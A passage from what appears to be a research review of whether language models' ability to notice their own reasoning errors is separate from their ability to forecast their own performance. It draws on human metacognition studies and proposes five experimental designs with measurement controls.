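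The exchange can even make a model's self-knowledge worse. For example, our model might come to believe it is careless and start flagging more freely, catching 80% of its wrong steps but also flagging 30% of its correct ones. It would then flag 40% of all steps. If it still assumed the old rates of 70% and 10%, it would conclude that half of its steps are wrong, although the true figure is still 20%.

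### How people notice their own slips

People often notice a mistake as soon as they make it. The psychologist Patrick Rabbitt began to study this in the 1960s, with tasks that required one quick choice after another. Rabbitt (1966) found that errors, and the responses people made to correct them, were 100 to 150 milliseconds faster than equivalent correct responses.

*Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) reviews Rabbitt's experiments on error detection and the research that followed. People in those experiments could reliably detect and correct their errors without feedback, but did so less well when the stimulus appeared only briefly. Rabbitt compared a decision to a committee that acts before all its members have voted and discovers its mistake as the remaining votes come in.

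On this account, a person notices a slip because more evidence arrives about the same stimulus. She needs a rule for how strong the evidence must be before she reports an error, but she doesn't need to know how often she makes such slips. In one experiment that Yeung and Summerfield describe, researchers paid participants in ways that encouraged them to report errors either freely or cautiously. The participants' reports fitted a model in which they felt varying degrees of confidence and moved the threshold for reporting an error according to the payment. Knowing one's error rate could affect the threshold in the same way, without being part of the evidence.

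People can also correct an error without being aware of it. Some corrections follow the error within 10 to 20 milliseconds, and people may make them even when told not to. Reporting an error is slower, and distracting tasks interfere with it more. In some eye-movement tasks, people corrected all their errors but noticed only half of them. The silent corrections that Silver and colleagues found in language models would therefore be weak evidence of awareness even in a person.

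### From single judgements to a view of oneself

The best evidence that people build self-knowledge from judgements about single answers comes from *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence* (Rouault, Dayan and Fleming, 2019). In its first experiment, 29 people judged which of two boxes contained more dots. Each block of 24 trials mixed two tasks, marked by different colours. Each task was either easy or difficult, and people either learned after each answer whether they were right or got no feedback. At the end of the block, they chose the task they thought they had done better on, knowing that their performance on it would determine a bonus.

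They got 85% of the easy trials and 67% of the difficult ones right, and feedback made no difference to their accuracy. They chose the easy task more often than the difficult one, by 28 percentage points when neither task had feedback and by 31 points when both did, so they could judge their relative performance almost as well without feedback.

They also underestimated themselves when they had no feedback. When only the difficult task had feedback, they chose it more often, again by 28 points, although they had done worse on it.

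In the third experiment, 46 other people rated their confidence after each answer that received no feedback. The difference in average confidence between the two tasks predicted which task they chose at the end. Once the researchers accounted for this, differences in accuracy and speed did not help predict the choice. People seem to have added up their confidence, much as in the argument about counting errors.

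Rouault and colleagues found that people whose confidence tracked their errors well also tended to have better self-knowledge, but the relationship was modest. They measured how well each person's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, corrected for skill at the task. This had a correlation of 0.35 with their measure of self-knowledge, how often the person picked the easy task, so it accounts for about 12% of the variation between people in that choice.

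The second experiment, which varied the blocks from 2 to 10 trials per task, fits less well with a running count. A running count should become more reliable with more trials. Longer blocks did help people distinguish the easy task from the difficult one when both had feedback, but made no detectable difference when neither did. Rouault and colleagues suggest that people may form a judgment early in a block and then stop updating it.

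Other studies also find only a partial connection. *Metacognition about the past and future* (2016) reports that people's overall confidence was similar before and after a decision, but that their forecasts were less well calibrated and less sensitive to changes in performance than their later judgements. That makes sense if a forecast relies on a long-run average while a later judgement also uses evidence from the trial.

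*Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias* (2024) found almost no correlation between people's overall ratings of their performance and their accuracy (r = 0.03) in a sample of over 3,400 people. Their confidence in individual answers did correlate with accuracy. But people worked at different levels of difficulty, so accuracy was a poor measure of their skill.

The brain evidence is similarly mixed. In *Formation of global self-beliefs in the human brain*, Rouault and Fleming (2020) found that parts of a network involved in confidence about single decisions also responded to people's overall estimates of their performance. Another region, the ventral striatum, followed those overall estimates regardless of momentary confidence.

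Influence may also run the other way. *The future of metacognition research* (2024) describes a proposal in which the two levels form a hierarchy and can affect each other. A student who feels sure of one answer may raise her estimate of her exam result, and then of her academic ability. Rouault and colleagues also suggest that beliefs about one's ability may affect confidence in single answers. They note that this could help people approach new tasks, but could also spread a low opinion of oneself from one task to another.

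### When injury or illness separates the two

Clinicians have reason to distinguish the two kinds of awareness, because a patient who knows that her memory is poor may still not notice when she forgets something. Toglia and Kirk (2000) proposed a model of awareness after brain injury that separates what a person knows before a task from the awareness that the task activates. They rejected a simple hierarchy and described a changing relationship between knowledge, beliefs, the task and its context.

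O'Keeffe, Dockree and colleagues (2006), in *Awareness of deficits in traumatic brain injury*, measured both kinds of awareness in 31 patients and 31 healthy people. They assessed knowledge of deficits with an interview and three questionnaires. To assess awareness during a task, they had people monitor their errors on work that required sustained attention. They also asked people to predict how well they would do on two cognitive tasks.

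People's predictions of their performance, the usual test of self-knowledge in language models, were strongly related to how well they noticed errors. Their knowledge of their deficits did not correlate with either measure. This is mixed evidence that knowing oneself and noticing errors are separate, since only one of the two measures of self-knowledge was related to error awareness in these people.

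Both results could have ordinary explanations. Sustained attention was associated with both noticing errors and predicting performance, so it may account for much of the link between them. A questionnaire about everyday difficulties covers much more than a laboratory task does, which could explain the missing correlation. With so few people, the study could also have missed a moderate relationship.

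A more recent review, *The neurological implications of metacognition* (2026), describes a pattern in which patients with brain injuries often understand their deficits fairly well in general but are much worse at noticing problems as they arise or anticipating them, so anticipation is again grouped with noticing errors.

Alzheimer's disease can produce something closer to the reverse. Patients are often unaware of their deficits, a condition called anosognosia. *The Petrified Self 10 Years After* (Lenzoni, Morris and Mograbi, 2020) argues that a major cause is the failure to store new information about oneself. In one study it reviews, patients estimated their performance more accurately after a test than before it, but an hour later their estimates had returned to the earlier level. They could tell how the test had gone, but this didn't change their lasting view of themselves.

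The argument about counting errors is missing a step, because a system must also carry its judgements forward. If it can't, even good monitoring won't give it accurate beliefs about itself.

The evidence on Alzheimer's disease is mixed. Lenzoni and colleagues also describe a study in which patients judged individual answers poorly but predicted their performance on the whole task accurately. *The dual-path hypothesis for the emergence of anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease* (2023) proposes that patients are unaware of their deficits because the disease damages error monitoring. If that is right, losing the ability to notice errors also impairs self-knowledge, and the two abilities are less independent than the memory explanation suggests.

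### Where the comparison with models fails

A language model that starts each conversation afresh is only partly like a patient who can't form new memories. The patient's view of herself is out of date, but it was once based on her own life. A model's beliefs about itself may come from text about people and other models, or from its developer's instructions, and may never have accurately described its own performance.

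The errors also differ. In Rabbitt's experiments, people usually knew the right response but pressed the wrong key because they were hurrying. A model that writes 17 × 4 = 78 may have computed the wrong product, and further processing might give the same answer. Tsui found that models rarely corrected errors they had actually made, even when those errors appeared in the user's message.

Yeung and Summerfield warn that the theories they review concern single, brief decisions, and they doubt whether the same principles extend to actions made up of hundreds of small decisions with no clear point at which to evaluate them. A long reasoning trace resembles such actions in many ways. Research on quick choices may therefore do little to explain how even people notice a bad step in a long proof.

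If an injury impairs one ability and leaves another intact, the human brain must use at least partly different processes for them. This doesn't show how a language model is organised, because a network trained on text could rely on the same processes for both abilities to a greater or lesser extent than the brain does. Developers can also train a model to make forecasts without training it to check its steps, whereas people learn both over years of doing tasks and seeing the results.

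The human studies show that monitoring can inform self-knowledge without guaranteeing it. Researchers have to test language models to find out whether this happens in them too.

### Withdrawing answers and asking for help

The battery that Cacioli published in April 2026 offers one such test. On five tasks, 20 models answered and then kept or withdrew their answers. On a sixth, with 72 items, they chose what to do before answering. They could answer directly, for full credit if right and none if wrong; ask for a hint, for at most half credit; or decline, for a quarter.

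If the same kind of self-awareness produced both decisions, models that withdrew mainly their wrong answers should also have sought help mainly when they needed it. Cacioli correlated the models' withdrawal scores with how often they answered directly and found a correlation of 0.17 (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.57).

This result is compatible with either no relationship or a fairly strong one. A study of 20 models would detect a true correlation of 0.5 only 62% of the time and one of 0.3 only 25% of the time. When Cacioli used the models' ranks instead of their scores, the correlation became −0.14. A few models with extreme scores can cause such a change, and DeepSeek-R1, which declined 98.6% of the items, may be one of them.

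Cacioli agrees that the correlation doesn't establish independence and relies more on individual models:

| Model | Withdrawal rate on wrong answers minus rate on right ones | Items answered directly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.4 points | 98.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.6 points | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.9 points | 98.6% |
| Gemma 27B | 10.9 points | 36.1% |

Sonnet 4.6 had the highest withdrawal score, yet it answered 71 of the 72 items without asking for help. Cacioli thinks Sonnet and GPT-5.4 monitor their answers but don't adjust their approach beforehand. He describes Gemma as the opposite case and Haiku as doing both.

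But a model that rarely asks for help may not need it. Under these rules, answering directly is better whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Sonnet scored 0.910, which fits 65 right answers out of 71 direct answers, plus one successful hint. If it had identified all six failures in advance and got each one right with a hint, its score would have risen only to 0.951. Sonnet could have had fairly good self-knowledge and still answered almost everything directly.

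The same problem affects Gemma, which might have sought help on the items it would have failed or might have been cautious about everything. Cacioli acknowledges that general risk aversion can lead a model to ask for hints and refuse to answer. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to compare each model's choices with how well it does on the same items without help.

Sonnet's withdrawal score is also less reliable than it looks, because it depends heavily on one task. The score averages five tasks, on which Sonnet scored between 8.3 and 93.0 points. The 93.0 comes from a task with 88 items, such as judging which of two numbers is larger. Sonnet's accuracy of 0.977 on this task implies that it got only two items wrong. Withdrawing both wrong answers and 6 of the 86 right ones would produce a score of 93.0. Without this task, Sonnet's average falls from 39.4 to 26.0 points.

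Each model saw each item once, so nobody knows how much the scores would change on a second run. Several of the 20 models belong to the same families, which makes the sample less varied than 20 unrelated models would be. Cacioli registered his plans for the other five tasks before collecting the data, but added the help-seeking task later as an exploratory extension. Its questions differed from those in the other tasks, so a model might have behaved differently just because the subject had changed.

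The battery also tests whole answers instead of reasoning steps. A model could earn a high withdrawal score just by recognising hard questions, and both decisions would then depend on the same sense of difficulty.

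## Experiments that would tell the two apart

The obvious experiment is to measure error awareness and self-knowledge in many models and see whether the scores correlate. Cacioli did roughly this with 20 models, which was too few to distinguish a fairly strong relationship from none. A standard approximation gives the number of models needed to detect a true correlation $r$:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{arctanh}(r)}\right)^2 + 3.$$

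The 1.96 reflects the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 reflects an 80% chance of detecting the correlation. Under this formula, a study needs about 29 models to detect a correlation of 0.5 and about 85 to detect a correlation of 0.3.

Those numbers are optimistic. Suppose each score has a reliability of 0.7, meaning two runs of the same test would correlate at 0.7 across models. A true correlation of 0.5 would then appear as about 0.35, and detecting it would take about 62 models. The formula also assumes the models are independent, but models from one developer share much of their training. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) compared 18 models on questions about their own behaviour, which is also far too few.

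Experiments that change one model, or compare different cases within it, need far fewer models. This reference proposes all five designs below, although published studies resemble parts of them. In each design, "separate abilities" means that different processes in the model produce its step judgements and its beliefs about itself, and "one shared ability" means that a single process produces both.

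### Design 1 (proposal): three judgements on the same problems

Researchers choose about 300 problems that a model solves between 15% and 85% of the time. In a fresh conversation, they ask the model to forecast its performance on each problem. The model then attempts every problem 20 times, rating each step as it writes and stating its confidence at the end.

The forecast is the same for all 20 attempts, so it can't distinguish the successful ones. The measure is whether the step ratings can. Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if attempt $j$ at problem $i$ succeeds, and let $m_{ij}$ be the lowest step rating in that attempt. Researchers fit

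$$\log\frac{P(Y_{ij}=1)}{P(Y_{ij}=0)} = a_i + b\,m_{ij},$$

where $a_i$ is a separate constant for each problem. It absorbs the problem's difficulty, and the forecast with it, so $b$ measures only what the step ratings add. A longer trace has more chances to contain a low rating, so the analysis should also include the number of steps. Fitting the same equation with final confidence in place of $m_{ij}$ would show whether the model's last judgement adds anything too.

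$b$ will be zero if one general sense of difficulty produces all three judgements, and positive if the model has a separate ability to notice errors. However, $b$ would also be positive if a more capable shared process estimated the chance of success from everything it had seen so far. To test for that, researchers could divide the problems by topic and see whether the topics with the best forecasts also have the best step ratings, as they should if one shared ability produces both. The sample-size formula applies to topics as well as models, so this would take about 29 topics even if the correlation were 0.5.

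*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing study. Three models attempted 100 software tasks, and separate agents built on the same models estimated the chance of success before, during and after each attempt. The agents estimating beforehand could read the code but not run or change it, while those estimating afterward saw the finished work.

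| | Actual success rate | Average estimate afterward | AUROC before | AUROC afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished work did not help any of the models tell successes from failures, though the samples were too small for any single difference to be significant. During the attempts, confidence fell in 71% of GPT's cases and 97% of Claude's, and it fell by nearly the same amount whether the attempt succeeded or failed.

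These results fit a shared sense of difficulty, but most of the AUROCs are so close to 0.5, or chance level, that the models showed little ability that could be shared. The study also had only one attempt per model at each task and no judgements of individual errors, so it can't provide the within-problem comparison.

Lower confidence alone doesn't show that a model has noticed an error. When Kaddour and colleagues told the agents to look for bugs before estimating their confidence, GPT's estimates fell by 11 percentage points for working solutions and 12 for faulty ones, so it became more cautious but no better at telling them apart. Claude's fell by 8 and 16 points, which looks more like noticing errors, although the difference was not significant (p = 0.09).

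### Design 2 (proposal): train one ability and test the other

Researchers make three copies of a model. They train the first to find and correct wrong steps, the second to forecast its success rate from the problem alone, and the third on the same amount of unrelated material. They then test all three on new problems, computing one AUROC for the forecasts across problems and another for the step ratings, which compares wrong steps with correct ones at the same position in attempts at the same problem.

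The following numbers are invented. Suppose that each AUROC has a margin of error of 0.03.

| Invented results | Forecast AUROC | Step AUROC | Average forecast | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.65 | 0.58 | 74% | 50% |
| Trained to check steps | 0.66 | 0.80 | 74% | 58% |
| Trained to forecast | 0.82 | 0.59 | 51% | 50% |
| Trained on unrelated material | 0.65 | 0.58 | 74% | 50% |

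Each kind of training improves the ability it targets and leaves the other unchanged, which psychologists call a double dissociation. The second copy's forecast AUROC rose by 0.17, so the forecast test can detect improvement. If researchers had trained only the first copy, its unchanged forecast score could have been due to an insensitive test.

Transfer can be measured as a fraction of the gain from direct training. Learning to check steps improved forecasts by 6% as much as training on forecasts directly (0.01 / 0.17), and learning to forecast improved step checking by 5% as much as training on it directly (0.01 / 0.22). These fractions should be near zero if the abilities are separate, but large if they are one shared ability, with both AUROCs rising to around 0.80 whichever task the researchers trained.

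The last two columns are easy to misread. The model was overconfident by 24 percentage points before training and by 16 after learning to check its steps. Its overconfidence fell because it solved more problems, while its average forecast stayed the same. A researcher who measured only overconfidence would wrongly conclude that error correction had improved the model's self-knowledge.

Real training does change task skill in this way. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models only to judge whether their own solutions were correct. The 7-billion-parameter model then averaged 38.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, almost the same as the 38.9% for a copy trained to solve problems. They did not measure forecasts, and anyone who added them would have to measure the success rates again after training.

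*Prospective Hindsight* (2026) illustrates the same confound. As a model was trained on tasks, the accuracy of its advance predictions of its own success rose from about 30% to about 80%, though it was never directly trained to predict. But it rarely predicted failure at any point in training, and a model that nearly always predicts success becomes more accurate just by succeeding more often.

The closest study of transfer is *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025). It trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B on two tasks. In one, the model stated its confidence as a number along with its answer. In the other, the model saw two questions and, before answering them, chose the one it was more likely to get right.

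Training on one task did not improve performance on the other. Training GPT-4.1-mini on comparisons, where it picks the question it would get right, changed the AUROC of its stated confidence by −0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.01). Training it on stated confidence changed its performance on comparisons by 0.00 (−0.02 to 0.03). Training on both tasks together improved stated confidence on new subjects by 0.03 more than training on stated confidence alone.

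Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learned two distinct routines. But both tasks concern whole answers and seem to need the same information. If skills this similar don't transfer, a lack of transfer between forecasting and step checking in Design 2 could come from the change of format alone. Researchers should therefore test each ability in two formats, such as numbers and pairwise choices for forecasts. They could then compare transfer between the abilities with transfer between two formats of one ability. If both were close to zero, the experiment would provide little evidence about whether the abilities are separate.

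There is also a hint that training self-knowledge increases self-checking. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B to state its confidence after solving grade-school problems. The target for every attempt at a problem was the share of ten attempts that succeeded, so the training taught the model its success rate and not which attempts contained errors. Even so, the share of responses with self-checking rose from under 1.5% to 20%, mostly when the model's confidence was low. Responses also grew longer, but most of the extra length disappeared when the researchers used random targets instead.

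This would count against fully separate abilities if the checks caught real errors, but Jang and colleagues counted checks without measuring whether the checks came after mistakes. That omission matters because *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), which analysed 15,282 traces from 15 models, found that training models to reason makes self-correction more common, but that the behaviours it amplifies are not the ones most associated with correct answers.

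Forecast training can also teach a shortcut. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to forecast their accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The correlation between forecast and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73. On medical and general academic topics outside the training set, however, the forecasts followed the consistency of a model's answers more closely than their accuracy. Consistency here means

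$$1 - \frac{H}{\log M},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the $M$ options. It is 1 if the model always picks the same option, even a wrong one. A forecaster that has learned this shortcut knows how settled its answers are, which is a narrower kind of self-knowledge than knowing how often they are right. The added training also left these networks unable to answer questions, so Design 2 would need a gentler method.

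### Design 3 (proposal): change a skill without telling the model

If a model has an up-to-date picture of its abilities, its forecasts should change when its abilities do. Researchers could test this by training a model to be better or worse at multiplication, using no text about its performance. Before and after the training, they would collect its forecasts and have it check the same set of traces, all written by the original model.

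The first measure is the change in the average forecast divided by the change in the success rate. If success at multiplication rises from 50% to 80% and the average forecast rises only from 60% to 66%, the ratio is 6/30, or 0.2. A ratio of 1 means that the average forecast changed as much as the success rate. The second measure is the change in the AUROC for step checking on the fixed traces. Forecasts and step checking should change together if they depend on one shared ability, but if the abilities are separate, forecasts can follow the success rate while step checking stays the same.

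Training the model to multiply better would also make it better at checking products by redoing them. A cleaner experiment would make the model careless, for example by training it to write products without intermediate steps, since it could still work out a product properly when asked to check one. The researchers should also collect forecasts for a skill they didn't train, such as geometry, in case the training lowered the model's confidence in everything.

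Raising the sampling temperature would be an easier way to lower a model's success rate, but it can't test forecasts. It changes neither the model's weights nor its prompt, so the model has no way to learn of the change. It can still test whether monitoring changes along with task skill. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, had four models answer 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures. Accuracy fell as the temperature rose, but for three of the four models, token probabilities still indicated which answers were right almost as well as before. Task skill can therefore change without a similar change in monitoring, at least for whole answers.

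The closest studies to the forecasting half changed a model's behaviour rather than its skill. Binder and colleagues found that self-predictions stayed accurate after such a change. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that training a model to predict itself also changes the behaviour it is predicting. On one test, the model's self-reports became more accurate, but so did a prediction based only on the average behaviour of other models, because the training had made the model more typical. Researchers should therefore measure the success rates again after training, and subtract from the model's gain in accuracy any gain in forecasts made without consulting it.

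### Design 4 (proposal): errors the model makes and errors it never makes

A person who knows that she mixes up sevens and ones can look out for that mistake. A model with a useful self-model should similarly have an advantage in noticing the errors it typically makes, but not errors it never makes.

Researchers have two models attempt the same calculations 200 times each. They pick wrong values that one model writes often and the other never does, with some from each model. If an error never appears in 200 attempts, its true rate is probably below 1.5%. They plant both kinds of error in otherwise identical traces, add correct traces to measure false alarms, and have both models check every trace.

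The measure is the same crossed comparison as for judging one's own traces, but $A_{ij}$ is now the AUROC with which model $i$ separates errors typical of model $j$ from correct steps. Crossing the models matters because typical errors are often more plausible than foreign ones, and so harder for any model to spot. Each model should have an advantage with its own typical errors if step checking and the self-model are parts of one ability, and a zero or negative advantage if they are separate.

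A null result would be ambiguous, because a model may repeat its original mistake when it checks, and this could cancel out any benefit of a self-model. Researchers could repeat the test after telling each model about its habits, for example that it often gets the last digits of products wrong. If this helps the model catch only its typical errors, the model can use this knowledge but wasn't already doing so. If it doesn't help, the problem may be in how the model checks its work.

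Existing evidence suggests that a model's typical errors are harder for it to detect than other errors. Tsui's models corrected planted errors far more often than errors they had made themselves, though the two kinds of error came from different problems. Similarly, the models trained by Yax and colleagues often forecast a high chance of success on questions where they reliably chose the same wrong option. A self-model would be most useful for these errors, since they are the most predictable.

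### Design 5 (proposal): train in a habitual slip

Researchers train ten copies of a model, each to make a different slip, such as dropping a minus sign when opening brackets or rounding too early. The slip appears in about a third of the places where it could, and the training text never mentions it. They ask each copy to describe the mistakes it tends to make, and separately have it check traces that contain its own slips.

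A judge reads each description without knowing which copy wrote it and guesses the slip, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. This guards against answers such as "I sometimes make sign errors", which would sound accurate for almost any model. The score for the step checks is the share of slips flagged minus the share of matching correct steps flagged.

If the two abilities are separate, some copies should describe their habit accurately but miss individual slips, or flag the slips but be unable to describe the habit. Finding both patterns, for different slips, would be a double dissociation. If they are one shared ability, the copies that describe their habit best should also be best at flagging it, and copies should start doing both at about the same point in training.

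A model might fail to flag a slip because the training has taught it false algebra, such as that −(x − 3) equals −x − 3. It would then be mistaken about mathematics, not just unaware of its own behaviour. To check for this, the researchers should put the same line in a user's message and ask the model whether it is correct. The test should use only slips that the model still identifies as wrong there.

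*Tell me about yourself*, by Betley and colleagues, comes closest to studying the descriptive half. It found that models could describe habits they had acquired in training. Design 5 also tests whether such a model notices the habit in a particular line.

### Separating task skill from monitoring with meta-d′

All five designs compare scores that depend on how good a model is at the task itself. Suppose a model says whether each step is right or wrong, then rates its confidence in that verdict. Its skill at judging steps is

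$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $H$ is the share of wrong steps it calls wrong, $F$ is the share of correct steps it calls wrong, and $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve.

This measure comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that each step gives the judge some noisy evidence. The judge says "wrong" if the evidence passes a threshold, and an ideal judge is more confident the further the evidence lies from that threshold. If correct and wrong steps are equally common and the threshold is halfway between their average evidence, an ideal judge with a $d'$ of 1 gets 69% of its verdicts right, and its confidence has an AUROC of 0.66. With a $d'$ of 2, it gets 84% right and the AUROC is 0.80. Both judges use all the evidence they have, so they monitor themselves equally well, and the 0.14 difference in AUROC comes entirely from task skill.

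Meta-d′, the $d'$ that an ideal judge would need to produce the model's confidence ratings, removes this effect. If a model has a $d'$ of 2 but its confidence has an AUROC of only 0.66, its meta-d′ is about 1. The ratio of meta-d′ to $d'$ is then 0.5, which means the model's confidence is only as informative as that of an ideal judge with half the model's $d'$. In the study by Servajean and Servajean, all three models had ratios below 1 on all three tasks, so their confidence missed some of the available information.

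The measure needs a task with two possible answers. Judging whether a step is wrong qualifies, but solving an open-ended problem does not. Cacioli shows that forcing open-ended answers into the same mould makes $d'$ and meta-d′ depend on the same table of confidence and correctness, so that the ratio comes out near 1 almost automatically. He had used the ratio in an earlier version of his own study and replaced it with

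$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})},$$

the fraction of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right that disappears once the confidence is known. For example, suppose a model is right half the time and has high confidence in 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Knowing its confidence removes about 28% of the uncertainty. In the corrected results, the four models scored between 0.15 and 0.30 on one set of questions, and the most accurate model had the lowest score.

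### Controls for the forecasts and the step judgements

Every experiment needs an outside model that sees the same text, to test whether a model judges itself better than another model could. The outside model should read the whole trace when judging steps, and see the same problems and record of past results when making forecasts. Zeng and colleagues trained models to predict how an edit to a prompt would affect their answers. Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, though in a comparison between Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, models did have an advantage in predicting themselves. Comparing against a simple rule is also useful. If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, always predicting "no change" is right 95% of the time, so Zeng and colleagues measured improvement over such a rule.

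Researchers should test how well a model notices its own errors separately from how well it notices planted ones, since planted errors may be easier to notice. If a training method improves detection of planted errors only, it has probably taught the model to spot text that looks out of place.

Barkan and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning so that models could not solve a task before forecasting. A better test would vary how much hidden reasoning the model can do. If its forecasts improve only when it can do enough to solve the task, it is probably attempting the task before forecasting. The forecast should also come from a separate conversation, because asking for it can affect how the model does the task. When Jang and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence before reasoning instead of afterward, its accuracy fell below that of the untrained model.

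Judge error can hide an ability. Suppose that 10% of steps are wrong, and that the judge catches 85% of them but also marks 3% of correct steps as wrong. Then about 76% of the steps it marks are really wrong, and about 98% of the others are really correct. If its mistakes are unrelated to the model's ratings, the measured AUROC is

$$0.5 + (0.76 + 0.98 - 1)(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5),$$

so a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear as 0.72.

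The judge's mistakes do more harm when they differ between models, because they can then create a false result. Cacioli originally reported that the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence, with a rank correlation of −1.00 across four models. But his automatic scorer had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, mostly because it did not recognise answers inside longer sentences. With corrected labels, the correlation was −0.80 on one set of questions and zero on the other. Researchers should therefore check a sample of the judge's verdicts by hand for every model and every condition, including each trained copy in Design 2.

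### What a confidence number measures

When models rate their confidence from 0 to 100, they mostly use a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models on three sets of questions and found that each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. With so many ties, a test of step ratings could miss doubts the model has but doesn't express. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 didn't help, because the ratings stayed near the top.

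A scale from 0 to 20 worked best, although the improvement was sometimes small. GPT-5.2's ratio of meta-d′ to $d'$ was 0.95 on this scale and 0.92 on the usual one. This finding also needs confirmation, because Dai and Wang calculated both quantities from the same confidence ratings, the practice Cacioli objects to.

A wider spread of confidence values does not necessarily separate correct answers from incorrect ones any better. Steyvers and colleagues added random noise to the confidence values they used for training, and GPT-4.1-mini then gave 81 different values on trivia questions instead of 12. Its overall AUROC stayed about the same (0.76 with noise and 0.77 without). The most important requirements for the five designs are that forecasts, step judgements and final confidence use the same scale, and that the conclusions hold on a second scale.

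Stated confidence may also reflect whether a model will stand by its answer more than whether the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence. The models learned only afterward that they could commit to the answer or withdraw it. Confidence on a verbal scale predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26 in AUROC across four models and two sets of questions. For token probabilities, the difference ranged from −0.06 to 0.14 and was mostly close to zero.

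A simple threshold could explain part of this. If a model withdraws every answer whose confidence falls below some threshold, its confidence will predict the decision almost perfectly, even if that confidence contains only information about correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that it shared with token probabilities. The remainder still predicted the decision, but its predictions of correctness were close to chance. In one model, Gemma 4, changing the activations along a direction linked to stated confidence also changed how often the model withdrew answers.

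A change in a model's general willingness to stand by its work could produce a false result in any of the designs. In Design 2, for instance, training a model to correct errors might reduce that willingness, which would lower its forecasts and its step ratings together and look like one shared ability. Researchers can guard against this by recording whether the model would keep or withdraw each attempt, then testing whether its ratings distinguish right from wrong attempts among those it would keep. They can also change only the stakes and check whether the step ratings change. If they do, the ratings reflect more than the estimated chance of an error. Servajean and Servajean found that models changed their answers in the expected direction when the prompt described one kind of mistake as risky.
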